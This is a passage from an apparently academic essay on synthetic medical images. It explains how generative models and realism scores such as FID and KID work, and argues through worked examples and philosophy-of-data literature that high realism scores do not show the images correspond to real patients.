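# Whether Realistic Synthetic Medical Images Correspond to Real Patients, and What Evidence Could Show It

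## Synthetic medical images and how their realism is scored

A synthetic medical image is an image of the body, such as an X-ray, an MRI scan or a microscope picture of tissue, produced by a computer model rather than acquired from a patient. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) cite a glossary definition from their employer, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), under which such images are also meant to reproduce relevant statistical and clinical characteristics of patient data. To assess whether a particular collection does so, researchers usually use a realism score, a number that measures how closely the collection matches a collection of real images.

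Synthetic medical images are in demand because real scans are expensive, privacy law restricts them, experts must label them by hand, and some diseases are rare. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (Sizikova, Badal and colleagues, 2024), a review by FDA researchers, says the most common use is to add synthetic images to the real ones used to train a diagnostic model, often to fill out a rare disease or a thinly represented group. Developers also test devices on synthetic images. The review sets a stricter standard for this use, because performance on a test set means little unless the set represents the patients for whom the device is intended. A hospital may share synthetic X-rays in place of its patients' own, though the model that generates them can accidentally reproduce a real patient's image. Teachers can use synthetic images as extra examples of findings that trainees would seldom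 see.

### How the images are made

Most synthetic images come from a generative model, a neural network that learns from a set of real images (the training set) and then produces new ones. Most of these models use one of two designs.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is really a pair of networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image G(z). The discriminator takes any image x and returns D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, write the training objective as

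min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where the first average runs over real images and the second over random inputs. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity, which means telling real from synthetic more accurately, and adjusts the generator to lower it. The generator therefore learns only through the discriminator's output, and it can do well by producing a few kinds of convincing image over and over. Zhou and colleagues list high fidelity and fast generation among the strengths of GANs, and limited diversity and unstable training among the weaknesses.

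A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a fixed procedure spoils each real image a little at a time:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, ε is new random noise drawn at each step, and βₜ sets how much of it is added. After enough steps only noise is left. The network learns to undo one step. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and applies the learned step repeatedly. This takes a lot of computation for high-resolution scans, so many medical systems use latent diffusion. An autoencoder first compresses each image into a small grid of numbers, the diffusion model works on those grids, and the autoencoder expands the result into a full image. *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers normally choose the autoencoder beforehand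 and freeze it, which determines what image information the generator can use. According to the review *Synthetic Cardiac MRI Image Generation using Deep Generative Models* (2026), diffusion models now often get better realism scores than GANs.

Either design can take an instruction along with the random numbers. The instruction may be a label such as a diagnosis, a sentence, or a map. RoentGen, which Sizikova and colleagues list, turns text into chest X-rays. In Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, the diffusion model receives an outline of the organ and the tumour at every denoising step. The layout of the anatomy follows the outline, while the model supplies texture and brightness. The outline also serves as an expert label for the finished image.

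Translation starts from a whole scan. Osuala, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI*, trained a GAN to generate post-contrast breast MRI slices from slices taken before the contrast agent was injected. The agent, usually based on gadolinium, makes tumours appear brighter, but some patients cannot safely have it. Other groups predict CT from MRI, because radiotherapy planning needs the tissue densities that CT records. Unlike the output of a text-to-image model, a translated image is based on a particular patient's scan. In the breast MRI example, the anatomy comes from the patient's own scan, but the model predicts how the tumour would brighten from what it learned from other women's scans.

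Physics-based simulation can produce synthetic images without a generative model. Sizikova and colleagues divide it into a digital model of the body and a digital model of the scanner. In the FDA's simulated breast imaging, for example, software tracks simulated X-rays through the body model and into the scanner model. A generative model trained only on images may not learn physical constraints and can produce impossible anatomy. A simulation follows the physics programmed into it, but its patients vary only in the ways its developers provided for. Simulation is also not fully independent of patient data, since most digital bodies began as outlines traced on scans of real people.

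### From a patient population to a single image

What a synthetic image can tell anyone about patients depends on the route by which it came from them. For a generative model the route has five stations:

patient population → patients scanned and archived → training set → learned distribution → single synthetic image

The patient population is everyone a claim is meant to cover, whether or not they ever had a scan. The learned distribution is the full range of images the trained model can produce and how often it produces each kind. Something can be lost at each step marked by an arrow.

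An image archive includes only people who were scanned and whose images were kept. According to figures that Sizikova and colleagues quote, children make up about 20% of the US population but 5% of its imaging studies. The breast MRI work of Osuala and colleagues uses an archive of 922 patients from one American hospital, scanned between 2000 and 2014. All of them had invasive cancer confirmed by biopsy, so the archive leaves out women with only benign lumps. Scanning also loses information, because it maps a continuous body onto a finite grid of pixels, and different bodies can produce the same image. Sizikova and colleagues call this lost information the "null space", a term from mathematics.

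Researchers narrow the data further, by choice and for convenience, when they turn an archive into a training set. One of the synthetic mammogram collections that Kahaki and colleagues examined came from a GAN trained on about 10,000 images, all of a single standard view, so it can produce only that view. Marshall and colleagues trained one of their liver models on roughly 13,250 images, which were slices from only 100 patients. They also cut off all CT intensities outside a chosen window and shrank every slice to 256 by 256 pixels. These steps are ordinary and sensible, but they determine what is missing from the training data.

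The model itself can cause the learned distribution to differ from the training set. In mode dropping, it fails to produce some kind of image that occurs in the training set; in the extreme form, mode collapse, nearly all its images look alike. In mode invention, it produces images with features that no real image had. In memorisation, it reproduces a training image, wholly or nearly, instead of making a new one. Some losses are subtler. Marshall and colleagues argue that the usual diffusion objective, an error averaged over pixels, smooths away irregular structure such as ragged tumour borders.

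The last arrow is a single draw from the distribution, and it removes context. One image does not show how often the model makes similar images. There is also no patient to go back to. Kahaki and colleagues describe a collection of 100,000 synthetic mammograms that a latent diffusion model generated without demographic information, and none is paired with a patient. A reader who doubts a shadow in one of them has no age, history or biopsy to consult. Developers may also restrict which images can be drawn. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, observed that the sample pictures in papers on photographic image models almost always came from a truncated version of the model, which produces better but less varied images.

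### How the scores work

When a synthetic image has a real counterpart, paired measures can compare the two pixel by pixel. *Metrics that Matter* (Deo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 28 papers on medical image generation from 2019 to 2024 and found that these measures were still the most common, even in work where no true counterpart existed. New images have no counterpart, so the comparison has to be between a collection of synthetic images and a collection of real ones. It also has to avoid raw pixels, because shifting an image sideways by one pixel changes almost every pixel value but leaves the image looking the same.

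*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes the common procedure for scoring realism. A ready-made neural network converts every image, real and synthetic, into a list of numbers (its features). Each collection becomes a cloud of points in the space of those features. A formula then measures how far apart the clouds are, or how much they overlap. The scores differ mainly in the formula, and each formula can be used with any choice of network.

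#### Fréchet Inception Distance

The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced for photographs. Its network is Inception-v3, trained to sort everyday photographs into categories such as animals and household objects. Each image yields 2,048 features from the network's last pooling layer. The method summarises each cloud by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ (which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together), treats the cloud as a multidimensional bell curve with that mean and covariance, and computes the distance between the two curves:

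FID = ‖μᵣ − μₛ‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½)

The subscript r stands for real and s for synthetic, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula gives one number for the two collections, which is lower when their means and covariances are closer and zero when they match.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Suppose the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A synthetic collection with mean 6 and standard deviation 2 scores 1 because every image is a little off, although the variety is right. A collection with mean 5 and standard deviation 1 has lost half the spread but also scores 1, so you can't tell from the score alone which error has occurred.

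The FID also has no fixed scale, because the estimate is biased and the bias shrinks as the samples grow. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) computed the FID between the training and test sets of a standard collection of real photographs. The true distance should be about zero, but with 10,000 images they got about 8.1. An FID from a few hundred scans therefore can't be compared directly with one from 50,000 photographs.

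#### Kernel Inception Distance

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) as a repair. It uses the same network but drops the bell curves. For any two images with feature lists x and y it computes a similarity,

k(x, y) = (xᵀy / d + 1)³

where xᵀy multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and d is the number of features. The score is then

KID = (average k over pairs of real images) + (average k over pairs of synthetic images) − 2 × (average k over mixed pairs)

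The kernel Inception distance (KID) uses the same inputs as FID and also gives one score for the whole collection, with a lower score meaning a closer match. It compares the similarity of mixed pairs, which take one image from each collection, with that of pairs from within a single collection. If both collections come from the same source, the two kinds of pair are equally similar on average and the terms cancel. The estimate is unbiased, which suits the small samples common in medicine. The similarity formula includes a cube, which makes the score sensitive to skew in the features as well as to their mean and spread.

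#### Precision, recall and coverage

Sajjadi and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, argued that one number cannot separate different failures and proposed two. The version of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues is simple enough to do by hand on a small example. Around each real image, in feature space, draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour (they use k = 3). Together the balls mark out the region where real images lie. Do the same around the synthetic images. Then:

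precision = share of synthetic images that fall inside at least one real ball

recall = share of real images that fall inside at least one synthetic ball

Precision and recall both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Precision measures whether the synthetic images look like real ones, and recall measures whether the model could have produced the real ones. In *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon et al., 2019), a model that drops modes but invents none has full precision and partial recall, and a model that invents modes but drops none has partial precision and full recall.

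Recall has a weak spot, which Naeem and colleagues identified. A stray synthetic image, far from all the others, gets an enormous ball, and that ball can take in real images that the model never comes near. Their alternative, coverage, draws balls around the real images only:

coverage = share of real images whose ball contains at least one synthetic image

They also calculated the coverage a perfect model would reach. If the real and synthetic collections come from the same source and are equally large, the neighbours of any real image are a random mixture of both. The ball around that image contains no synthetic images only when its k nearest neighbours are all real, which for large collections has a probability of about 1 in 2ᵏ. With k = 5, a perfect model should therefore reach about 0.97. Coverage is easier to interpret than FID because FID has no such universal reference score.

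### Medical features, and which real images count

All these scores use a network trained on photographs of everyday things, which may not detect the features that matter in medical images. Several variants therefore replace that network. RadFID keeps the Fréchet formula but takes features from a network trained on RadImageNet, a set of about 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. In *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, Konz and colleagues (2024) replaced the network with radiomic features, which are standardised measurements of intensity and texture.

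Whether medical features give better scores is unsettled. Woodland and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, computed Fréchet distances with eleven networks and found that those trained on photographs ranked generative models more as human experts did than those trained on RadImageNet. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026), in *M3-Score*, got a result that favors medical features. They used a newer kind of network, also trained on RadImageNet, to tell real brain MRI from diffusion-model images, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.819, where 0.5 is guessing. Inception features scored 0.555. The two findings are compatible, because a network can detect differences between real and synthetic images without ranking models as experts do. A network that separates images which experts confuse might be detecting an anatomical fault, or only a harmless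 trace of how the images were made.

The choice of network can change how a single model is judged. Marshall and colleagues trained their generators directly to lower the Fréchet distance. On brain MRI, the radiomic distance then fell from 58.45 to 5.98, while KID barely changed (0.0294 before, 0.0298 after).

The other choice is which real images to compare the synthetic ones with. Papers discuss this choice less, and practice varies a good deal.

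| Work | Features from | Real images used as reference | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heusel and colleagues, photographs | Inception-v3 | the whole training set | 50,000 |
| Bińkowski and colleagues, small photographs | Inception | 10,000 held-out test images | 25,000 |
| Seyfarth and colleagues, chest X-rays | RadImageNet network | 5,000 held-out test images | 5,000 |
| Seyfarth and colleagues, lung CT | MedicalNet network | 49 held-out test scans | 800 |
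| Marshall and colleagues, score as training objective | several, photographic and medical | the training set | running pool of 5,000 |

Held-out images are the better reference because the model has not learned from them. *Assessment of Conditional Diffusion Model for Synthetic Histopathology Image Generation* (2026) also scores its synthetic tissue images against real test data. In medicine, however, the held-out set is often very small. A covariance matrix estimated from 49 scans can describe variation in at most 48 independent directions, no matter how many features the network produces.

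Testing against held-out images is also less informative than it may seem. Seyfarth and colleagues carefully split their data so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets, but both sets still came from the same archives. A score against either set therefore evaluates only the step from the training set to the learned distribution, and provides no information about people who never reached the archives. Even for that step, the score can be misleadingly good. A model that simply returned its training images would get a perfect FID against the training set, and would score about as well against held-out images as real images do. And because FID and KID describe collections of images, neither can be used to assess a single image.

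A good score is evidence that a collection of synthetic images resembles a sample of an archive in the features computed by a chosen network. People usually want these images to support other claims, such as that tumours of a particular shape occur in real patients or that a device will work on next year's patients. Inferring such claims from a good score requires a further argument, and it is not obvious that a good one exists.

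## The argument that realism does not show an image matches any patient

A collection of synthetic images can get a perfect realism score and still badly misrepresent patients. Examples with a single feature show this. Suppose a network turns every image into one number that, generously, captures exactly the medical property of interest. The Fréchet distance is then the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

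### Worked examples with one feature

In the first example, patients fall into two equal groups. The feature is −1 in one group and +1 in the other, so the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model instead produces values along a single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. Both differences are zero, so the distance is zero, the best possible score. Yet about 38% of the synthetic images fall within 0.5 of zero, where there are no patients.

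The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) misses the fault too. With one feature its similarity formula is (xy + 1)³, which multiplies out to x³y³ + 3x²y² + 3xy + 1. Averaging over pairs and collecting terms gives

KID = (difference in mean x³)² + 3 × (difference in mean x²)² + 3 × (difference in mean x)²

The means of x, x² and x³ are 0, 1 and 0 in both collections, so the KID is zero apart from sampling noise. The collections first differ in the mean of x⁴, which is 1 for the patients and 3 for the bell curve, but the KID's cubic formula only uses powers up to the third. Precision would detect the problem, provided the real values have a little natural spread, because the balls around the real images would stay close to −1 and +1 and the synthetic images in the gap would fall outside them. So this is a weakness of two popular formulas, and a researcher who suspects it can use another.

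In the second example, 95% of patients have values spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The other 5% have a subtype of the disease, and their values are spread around 3 with the same standard deviation. Together, the patients have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 1.195. A model that reproduces the main group perfectly but omits the subtype has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its distance is 0.15² + 0.195², or about 0.06. Shifting every image by a quarter of a unit, with no patients lost, would give a distance of 0.25², which is also about 0.06. By this measure, losing every patient with the subtype is therefore no worse than a slight calibration error. Coverage would fall by five percentage points at most, because only 5% of the real images have lost their synthetic neighbours.

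In the third example, the model reproduces the archive's distribution exactly, but the archive misrepresents the patient population. The subtype makes up 10% of patients but 1% of the archive, perhaps because people who have it seldom reach the hospital that kept the scans. The model scores 0 and repeats the archive's tenfold error. If the subtype again lies 3 units from the rest, the model's distance from the patient population is about 0.16, but nobody can compute that from the archive. A better model that produced the subtype 10% of the time would score 0.16 against the archive and look worse than the model that matches it. Changing the formula or the network does not help, because every score compares the model with the archive. Held-out images from the same archive do not help either, because the subtype makes up only 1% of them too.

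A model that returns its training images also scores almost perfectly, but every image it returns corresponds to a patient because it is that patient's scan. The bell-curve model in the first example got the same score, although more than a third of its images corresponded to nobody, so the score can't distinguish the two cases. The copying model is also useless for most purposes because it adds nothing to the archive and reveals private scans, so developers evidently want more than correspondence with patients.

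*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) applies the same reasoning to experimental physics data generated by large language models. It describes a "reference class fallacy": many processes can share a set of statistical properties, but only some of them obey the relevant physical laws. In one case, an unguided model produced data for an electrical experiment that resembled the real measurements only superficially, with plausible bell-curve noise and a strong correlation between voltage and current.

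### The argument from grounding

Jin, Sinha and two colleagues, all computer scientists at Simon Fraser University, make a more general argument in *Ethical Medical Image Synthesis* (2025). They set it out as an axiom, a theorem and a corollary, and it does not depend on any particular formula.

The axiom is that any model, or combination of models, only approximates the complex phenomenon it models. They support it with the statistician George Box's aphorism that all models are wrong but some are useful. They use "model" broadly, for anything that contains information extracted from a phenomenon, including datasets, medical knowledge, clinical experience and computer programs.

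They then arrange these models in layers above the patients:

- At the bottom are the real medical phenomena, in patients.
- The first layer is the "knowledge-dataset model". It consists of the real training images plus whatever human knowledge developers build into the generator, for example through its architecture or its training objective.
- The second layer is the generative model, which approximates the first.
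- The third is any downstream model that learns from synthetic images, such as a diagnostic one.

The diagram shows a building in which only the ground is solid. The floors are imaginary spaces, and an item on one floor needs a pillar connecting it to something below.

Symbolic authenticity is support from sound logical or mathematical inference within a layer. A generator makes such inferences when it blends features of several training images according to the patterns it learned. Grounding authenticity is support from a lower layer, and only empirical evidence about specific instances can establish it. In this scheme, checking synthetic images for realism is a way to ground them in the first layer, which consists of the knowledge and the dataset.

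According to Theorem 1, a model's synthetic images are not grounded in real medical phenomena just because they are realistic, meaning that they agree well with the training data and medical knowledge. The proof is roughly as follows.

1. The generator only approximates the knowledge-dataset layer, by the axiom, so some of its images will lack support even there.
2. Other images do have that support. They are reasonable interpolations within the layer, which gives them symbolic authenticity.
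3. The knowledge-dataset layer only approximates patients, by the axiom again, so support in that layer does not automatically extend to patients.
4. To extend it, someone has to identify patients who present the same imaging phenomena.
5. A realism score identifies no such patients. Until someone finds them, nobody can claim that the images are grounded in real medical phenomena, however realistic they are.

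Jin and colleagues define misinformation as presenting synthetic images, or systems built on them, in ways that may lead people to assume the images came from patients. Realism does not remove this risk. They do not object to imitation itself, and compare a labelled synthetic image to a novel and an unlabelled one to fake news.

They also object to FID and KID in particular because the network that supplies the features is itself a model. A score based on it grounds the images in that network, which is only a stand-in for the medical data. They would accept such a score only if the network has passed rigorous tests of its own medical grounding, the developers declare its limits, and a further evaluation compares the images directly with patients' images or medical knowledge. The scores failed in the worked examples above even though those examples avoided this problem by assuming a perfect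 feature.

### Testing the proof

The first step of the proof, that there will always be synthetic images without support in the training data, does not follow from the axiom. The axiom is about what a model leaves out, and a model can leave things out without adding anything false. The model that dropped a subtype does not fully represent its training set, as the axiom predicts, but all its images are of a kind that patients have. The copying model leaves out everyone who is missing from the archive but adds nothing new.

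It may well be true for other reasons. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, gives two that apply to GANs and diffusion models. First, the space of possible outputs is so vast that no training set could show which parts of it are genuine possibilities, so a model that has to go beyond its examples will sometimes be wrong. Second, real data tend to lie in separate regions, and a model can generate outputs that fall between them. Diffusion models are prone to this because neural networks learn smooth approximations even where the true distribution has sharp edges. The bell curve over two groups is a simple example. Rathkopf also cites medical cases in which GANs added a fracture-like line to an unbroken bone or a lesion to healthy tissue.

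These reasons support the view that some images will be wrong, but a radiologist can't use them to work out which ones, or whether the rate is closer to one in ten or one in a million.

The theorem holds without its first step. The theorem is only that realism is not enough to establish grounding, and a single counterexample proves this. The bell-curve model is such a counterexample, and arguably more persuasive than the axiom, because anyone can check the arithmetic.

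The axiom also fails to separate a real X-ray from a synthetic one. Jin and colleagues count datasets as models, so it applies to an archive of real scans as much as to a generator, and neither represents patients fully. The two images differ in how they were produced. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, define data as records of a process of inquiry that involves interacting with the world. Researchers expect such records to be informative because they believe that the thing under study helped to cause them. For an X-ray, radiation passed through a particular chest on its way to the detector. Bokulich's *Towards a Taxonomy of the Model-Ladenness of Data* also distinguishes real from synthetic data by physical interaction with the world.

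Physical contact doesn't guarantee accuracy. Bokulich and Parker give the example of a rain gauge that reads 35 mm when wind has carried some of the rain past it. Correcting for the wind gives 41 mm, which may be slightly too much. Bokulich also describes a case where satellite and weather-balloon records disagreed with climate models, and the models turned out to be mostly right. She concludes that researchers should assess the reliability of data, processed or not, and never assume it. Helm et al. (2024), in *Generating reality and silencing debate*, observe that synthetic data make it harder to think of any data as a direct reflection of reality. A real scan can mislead, for instance when the patient moved or has a metal implant. But the patient can be examined again, and a second scan or a biopsy may show whether the first scan was accurate.

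Everyone in the training set is part of a generated image's causal history, though the image is not of any of them. Rathkopf's example is a website that generates pictures of cats. People normally assume that a photograph shows a particular animal, and by that standard every picture on the site is a misrepresentation. But someone who knows where the pictures come from can still learn what pictures of cats tend to look like.

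The theorem does not fit translated images well. Jin and colleagues include image-to-image translation in their definition of medical image synthesis, and they describe finding matching patients as almost impossible. But when a model predicts a woman's post-contrast breast MRI from her pre-contrast scan, the matching patient is the woman herself. If she did receive the contrast agent, as the women in a training archive did, researchers can compare the prediction with her actual post-contrast scan. Finding a match is a serious obstacle only for images that are not generated from a particular patient's data.

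The theorem is true, but largely because of how grounding is defined. If grounding requires empirical evidence about a specific image, and the only acceptable evidence is a patient with the same imaging phenomena, then a score that compares two collections can't provide it, with or without the axiom. The theorem is also weaker than it may sound, because an image is ungrounded until someone produces a matching patient, even if thousands of such patients exist.

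The definition also doesn't specify what counts as the same phenomena. Training images come from actual patients, so a synthetic image that is close enough to one of them already has a known matching patient, but the proof doesn't define "close enough". Under a very strict tolerance, only copies would match, because even two scans of one person on the same day differ pixel by pixel. Under a loose one, such as "both show a 2 cm nodule in the right lung", a great many synthetic images would match.

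### Three senses of grounding

Much of the difficulty disappears once one separates three claims that people may have in mind when they call synthetic images grounded.

The first claim is that this image matches a patient, meaning that some actual person has or had a body that would produce it to within a stated tolerance. The second is that this kind of finding occurs in patients, such as a tumour of this shape or these two abnormalities together. The third is that each kind of finding is as common among the synthetic images as it is in the patient population. The models from the worked examples differ in which of these claims are true of them.

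| Model | Fréchet distance from the archive | Do its images match patients? | Do its kinds of finding occur? | Are its frequencies right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve over two groups | 0 | Not the 38% near the middle of the gap | Not those in the gap | No |
| Subtype dropped | 0.06 | Not known | Yes | No: 0% where 5% is right |
| Exact fit to a skewed archive | 0 | Not known | Yes | No: 1% where 10% is right |
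| Stored training images | about 0 | Yes | Yes | Only if the archive's are right |

Jin and colleagues' test, which looks for a real patient to match each synthetic image, suits the first claim. They admit that it would be very expensive, because matching n synthetic images would mean acquiring many more real ones, then searching, verifying and matching them. Collecting n real images would be cheaper. The arithmetic supports them for rare findings. If one patient in 1,000 has a finding, a researcher needs about 3,000 scans for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A failed search also can't rule the finding out. Seeing no case in 3,000 scans is good evidence only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000.

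The second claim needs much less evidence, because one patient with a finding shows that it occurs, however many synthetic images display it. Matching images to patients can't establish the third claim. With the skewed archive, researchers might find a patient for every synthetic image, and the subtype would still be ten times too rare. To check frequencies, they need a representative sample of patients. A developer who uses synthetic images to estimate how a device will perform in a population is relying on the third claim.

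### Evidence without a matching patient

People often accept claims of the second kind without a matching patient. An archive that contains 9 mm and 11 mm lung nodules is good evidence that 10 mm nodules occur, even if it contains none. This inference relies on knowing that nodules vary continuously in size. It fails for features that don't vary continuously. A chest X-ray either shows a pacemaker or does not, so an image with a half-transparent pacemaker matches no patient. A network's features may place synthetic images of the 10 mm nodule and the half-transparent pacemaker between real images. Recognizing that only the nodule is plausible takes knowledge about bodies and devices, which a realism score doesn't include.

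So step 4 of the proof is too strict if it means that an image can be grounded, in any sense, only by matching a patient. Ordinary induction can support a claim about a kind of finding. Jin and colleagues partly allow for this when they propose that evaluators judge realism against patients' images "and/or medical knowledge". But their main conclusion still holds, because medical knowledge supports the claim in the nodule example, and a high realism score would not replace that knowledge.

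Rathkopf develops this into a general account of how scientists can rely on generative models that sometimes invent things. In this account, scientists should evaluate the whole workflow around the model. For example, AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, can produce a neat, compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. Its developers reduced this problem in training but could not remove it. The system therefore generates many candidate structures and ranks them using chemistry-based penalties, such as for overlapping atoms, and error estimates from a part of the network trained to make them. It also marks the low-confidence parts of the chosen structure. The developers tested the ranking and the confidence scores on data from outside the training set. Biologists therefore have evidence about how well these checks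 work and don't need a matching molecule for every prediction.

A second case concerns a collection as a whole. SEEDS, a diffusion model for weather forecasting, typically generates 512 possible states of the weather for a given date. Its developers acknowledge that they cannot rule out physically impossible states, in which the temperatures and pressures could not occur together. But each forecast has little effect on the probabilities calculated from the full set, and the developers check those probabilities against weather that the model did not learn from. The equivalent for synthetic scans would be to test the frequencies in a collection directly and accept a few impossible images. That is reasonable if the impossible images are rare and don't all err in the same direction.

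Both cases depend on what scientists already know. Rathkopf argues that such workflows are possible only where knowledge of the subject is mature, and that past success is evidence of future success only if the new conditions are similar in the relevant ways. This is awkward for medicine because developers particularly want synthetic images for rare diseases, where doctors have seen few cases and are least able to say which variations are possible.

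Researchers can also use past errors to set a margin of error for a new conclusion drawn from synthetic data. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) considers a researcher who has only synthetic data for the question at hand. The researcher finds related earlier questions for which real data were available, and measures how much the conclusions from synthetic and real data differed. Suppose there are 19 earlier questions and the new one is exchangeable with them, which roughly means that nothing sets it apart in advance. The chance that its error will be the largest of the 20 is then at most one in 20, so the largest past error can serve as a margin of error. This works even if the synthetic data are poor, although the margin will then be wide. The researcher does have to defend the assumption of exchangeability, which a new scanner or a disease unlike the earlier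 ones could easily break. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026), a review of such methods, likewise says that each method's guarantees depend on its assumptions.

Neither approach needs a patient for each image, but at some point both need real observations that are relevant to the claim.

### Labels and hypotheses

Jin and colleagues also argue that a synthetic image can never have a gold-standard diagnostic label, even when the developer generated it to show a particular diagnosis. A gold-standard diagnosis combines clinical, radiological and pathological information about a patient, and a synthetic image has no patient. The best available label is a "silver standard", the consensus of experts who look at the image.

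The argument seems right for diagnoses that depend on something outside the image. Suppose a developer asks a generator for a malignant breast tumour and gets a convincing picture. The label "malignant" records only what the developer requested. There is no tissue for a pathologist to examine, so experts can only say what they would suspect. We can still ask what share of real tumours with this appearance are malignant, but answering that requires biopsies from real patients and gives a probability for a kind of image.

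The argument is weaker for labels that describe the image or the simulated body. In a physics-based simulation, the developer placed the lesion and knows its exact size and position, which is more than a radiologist knows about a real one. A tumour outline given to a diffusion model can also serve as a label, though someone has to check that the model followed it. Jin and colleagues limit their claim to diagnostic and classification tasks, so these cases don't contradict it, but they do show that it would be too broad to say synthetic images have no ground truth.

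The theorem also doesn't rule out using synthetic images for discovery. Jin and colleagues compare these images to scientific theories because both can suggest new possibilities, which researchers must then test in the real world. For example, a model might combine two abnormalities that no image in its training set shows together. The image would be interesting because it has no known match, and a radiologist might then look for patients who have both abnormalities.

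It also makes automatic filtering risky. Rathkopf discusses a proposal by Aithal and colleagues to define hallucinations as outputs that fall where real data are very sparse, and to discard them. Their filter flags images where the model's prediction kept changing during denoising, and it removed 95% of hallucinations in tests where the researchers knew the true distribution. Rathkopf objects that in scientific work an output between known groups may be an error or a discovery, and the filter would remove both. That loss may be acceptable for a training set meant to be safe, but it would defeat the purpose of a search for unknown variants of a disease.

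### Adequacy for a purpose

On a rival view, whether data match reality is the wrong question. According to Bokulich and Parker, data are neither good nor bad in themselves, and misrepresentation matters only if it stops users achieving their aim. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, discusses the same standard for scientific models. The standard therefore applies to synthetic images whether we treat them as data or, since nobody acquired them from the world, as the output of a model.

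Bokulich and Parker distinguish two kinds of adequacy. A dataset is adequate in an instance if using it in a particular way would achieve the purpose, or would be very likely to. It is adequate given resources if the user's information and tools provide some coherent way of achieving the purpose with it. Suppose a year of rain-gauge readings, simply added up, gives a total within 8% of the truth. Used this way, the readings are adequate for estimating annual rainfall to within 10% but not to within 5%. If the meteorologist also has good wind records and a correction formula, the readings may become adequate for the stricter purpose.

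The skewed archive is a good medical parallel. Suppose a device detects 90% of patients with the subtype and raises a false alarm for 10% of everyone else. In the patient population, where 10% have the subtype, half of its alarms are correct. Among synthetic images that reproduce the archive's 1%, only one alarm in 12 is correct. A developer could use these images to estimate the detection rate, if there are enough of them and they show the subtype faithfully. Without correction, though, the images would lead the developer to badly underestimate how often an alarm is correct. A developer who knows that 10% of patients have the subtype could reweight the results to fix this, so in Bokulich and Parker's terms the images are adequate for this purpose only with that knowledge.

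Some experiments support judging images by their use. *You Don't Have to Be Perfect to Be Amazing* (2023) evaluated synthetic images in experiments on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and found an unavoidable trade-off between fidelity and variety. Different tasks required different properties, and even low fidelity and mode collapse did not always make the images less useful. These results are evidence of usefulness for training models, but they don't show that the images would be adequate for estimating how common a disease is.

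If synthetic images are judged by their adequacy for a purpose, Jin and colleagues are wrong on one point, because matching no patient is not a fault for every purpose. But someone still has to show with evidence that a set of images would achieve its purpose. If the purpose is to learn whether a certain finding occurs in patients, that means looking for patients who have it. Bokulich and Parker also say that the causes of data limit what the data can be evidence for, and that nobody could use a rain gauge to learn the mass of a distant asteroid. Similarly, images from a generator trained on one hospital's archive are poor evidence about people who never go there, whatever the user's purpose.

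Their view also assumes that someone knows the purpose. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research to argue that the standard can stop being a good tool when the people using the data are not the people who generated it. Published collections of synthetic images are often used this way. A team that releases 100,000 synthetic mammograms cannot test them for every later use, and later users may not know what the generator left out. It may also be unclear what users need. Pattinson and Oliver, in *What are the useful characteristics of synthetic data?*, found little published on the question and interviewed 19 researchers from various sectors.

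Some scholars go further and give up correspondence as the standard for synthetic data. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, argues that such data imitate real observations without referring to anything, and that their quality depends on what they do. Researchers ordinarily justify data by tracing them to their origin, but they justify synthetic data by the performance of the model trained on them. If a model misses a certain brain tumour because there are too few scans of it, developers generate more scans and test whether the model then recognises real tumours. Unrealistic images may even help, because a model trained on extreme variety may cope with the real world as one more variation. Jacobsen (2025), in *Machine Learning, Synthetic Data, and the Politics of Difference*, similarly describes a move towards deliberately generating heterogeneous data.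 Friedman, however, warns in *On synthetic medical data* that putting scalability ahead of fidelity produces "zombie data" and erodes trust and patient-centred care.

Offenhuber's account fits training data well, but it only moves the need for correspondence. Offenhuber partly recognises this, writing that the requirement has shifted from the data to the trained model. In the brain tumour example, the developers still have to test the model on real tumours, which could reveal whether the synthetic scans were misleading. A developer who tests a device on synthetic images has no such later check. If the images leave out a subtype of the disease, the test will not reveal the device's failures on that subtype, and the first evidence of them will come from patients.

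## Experiments on simulated anatomy whose true statistics are known

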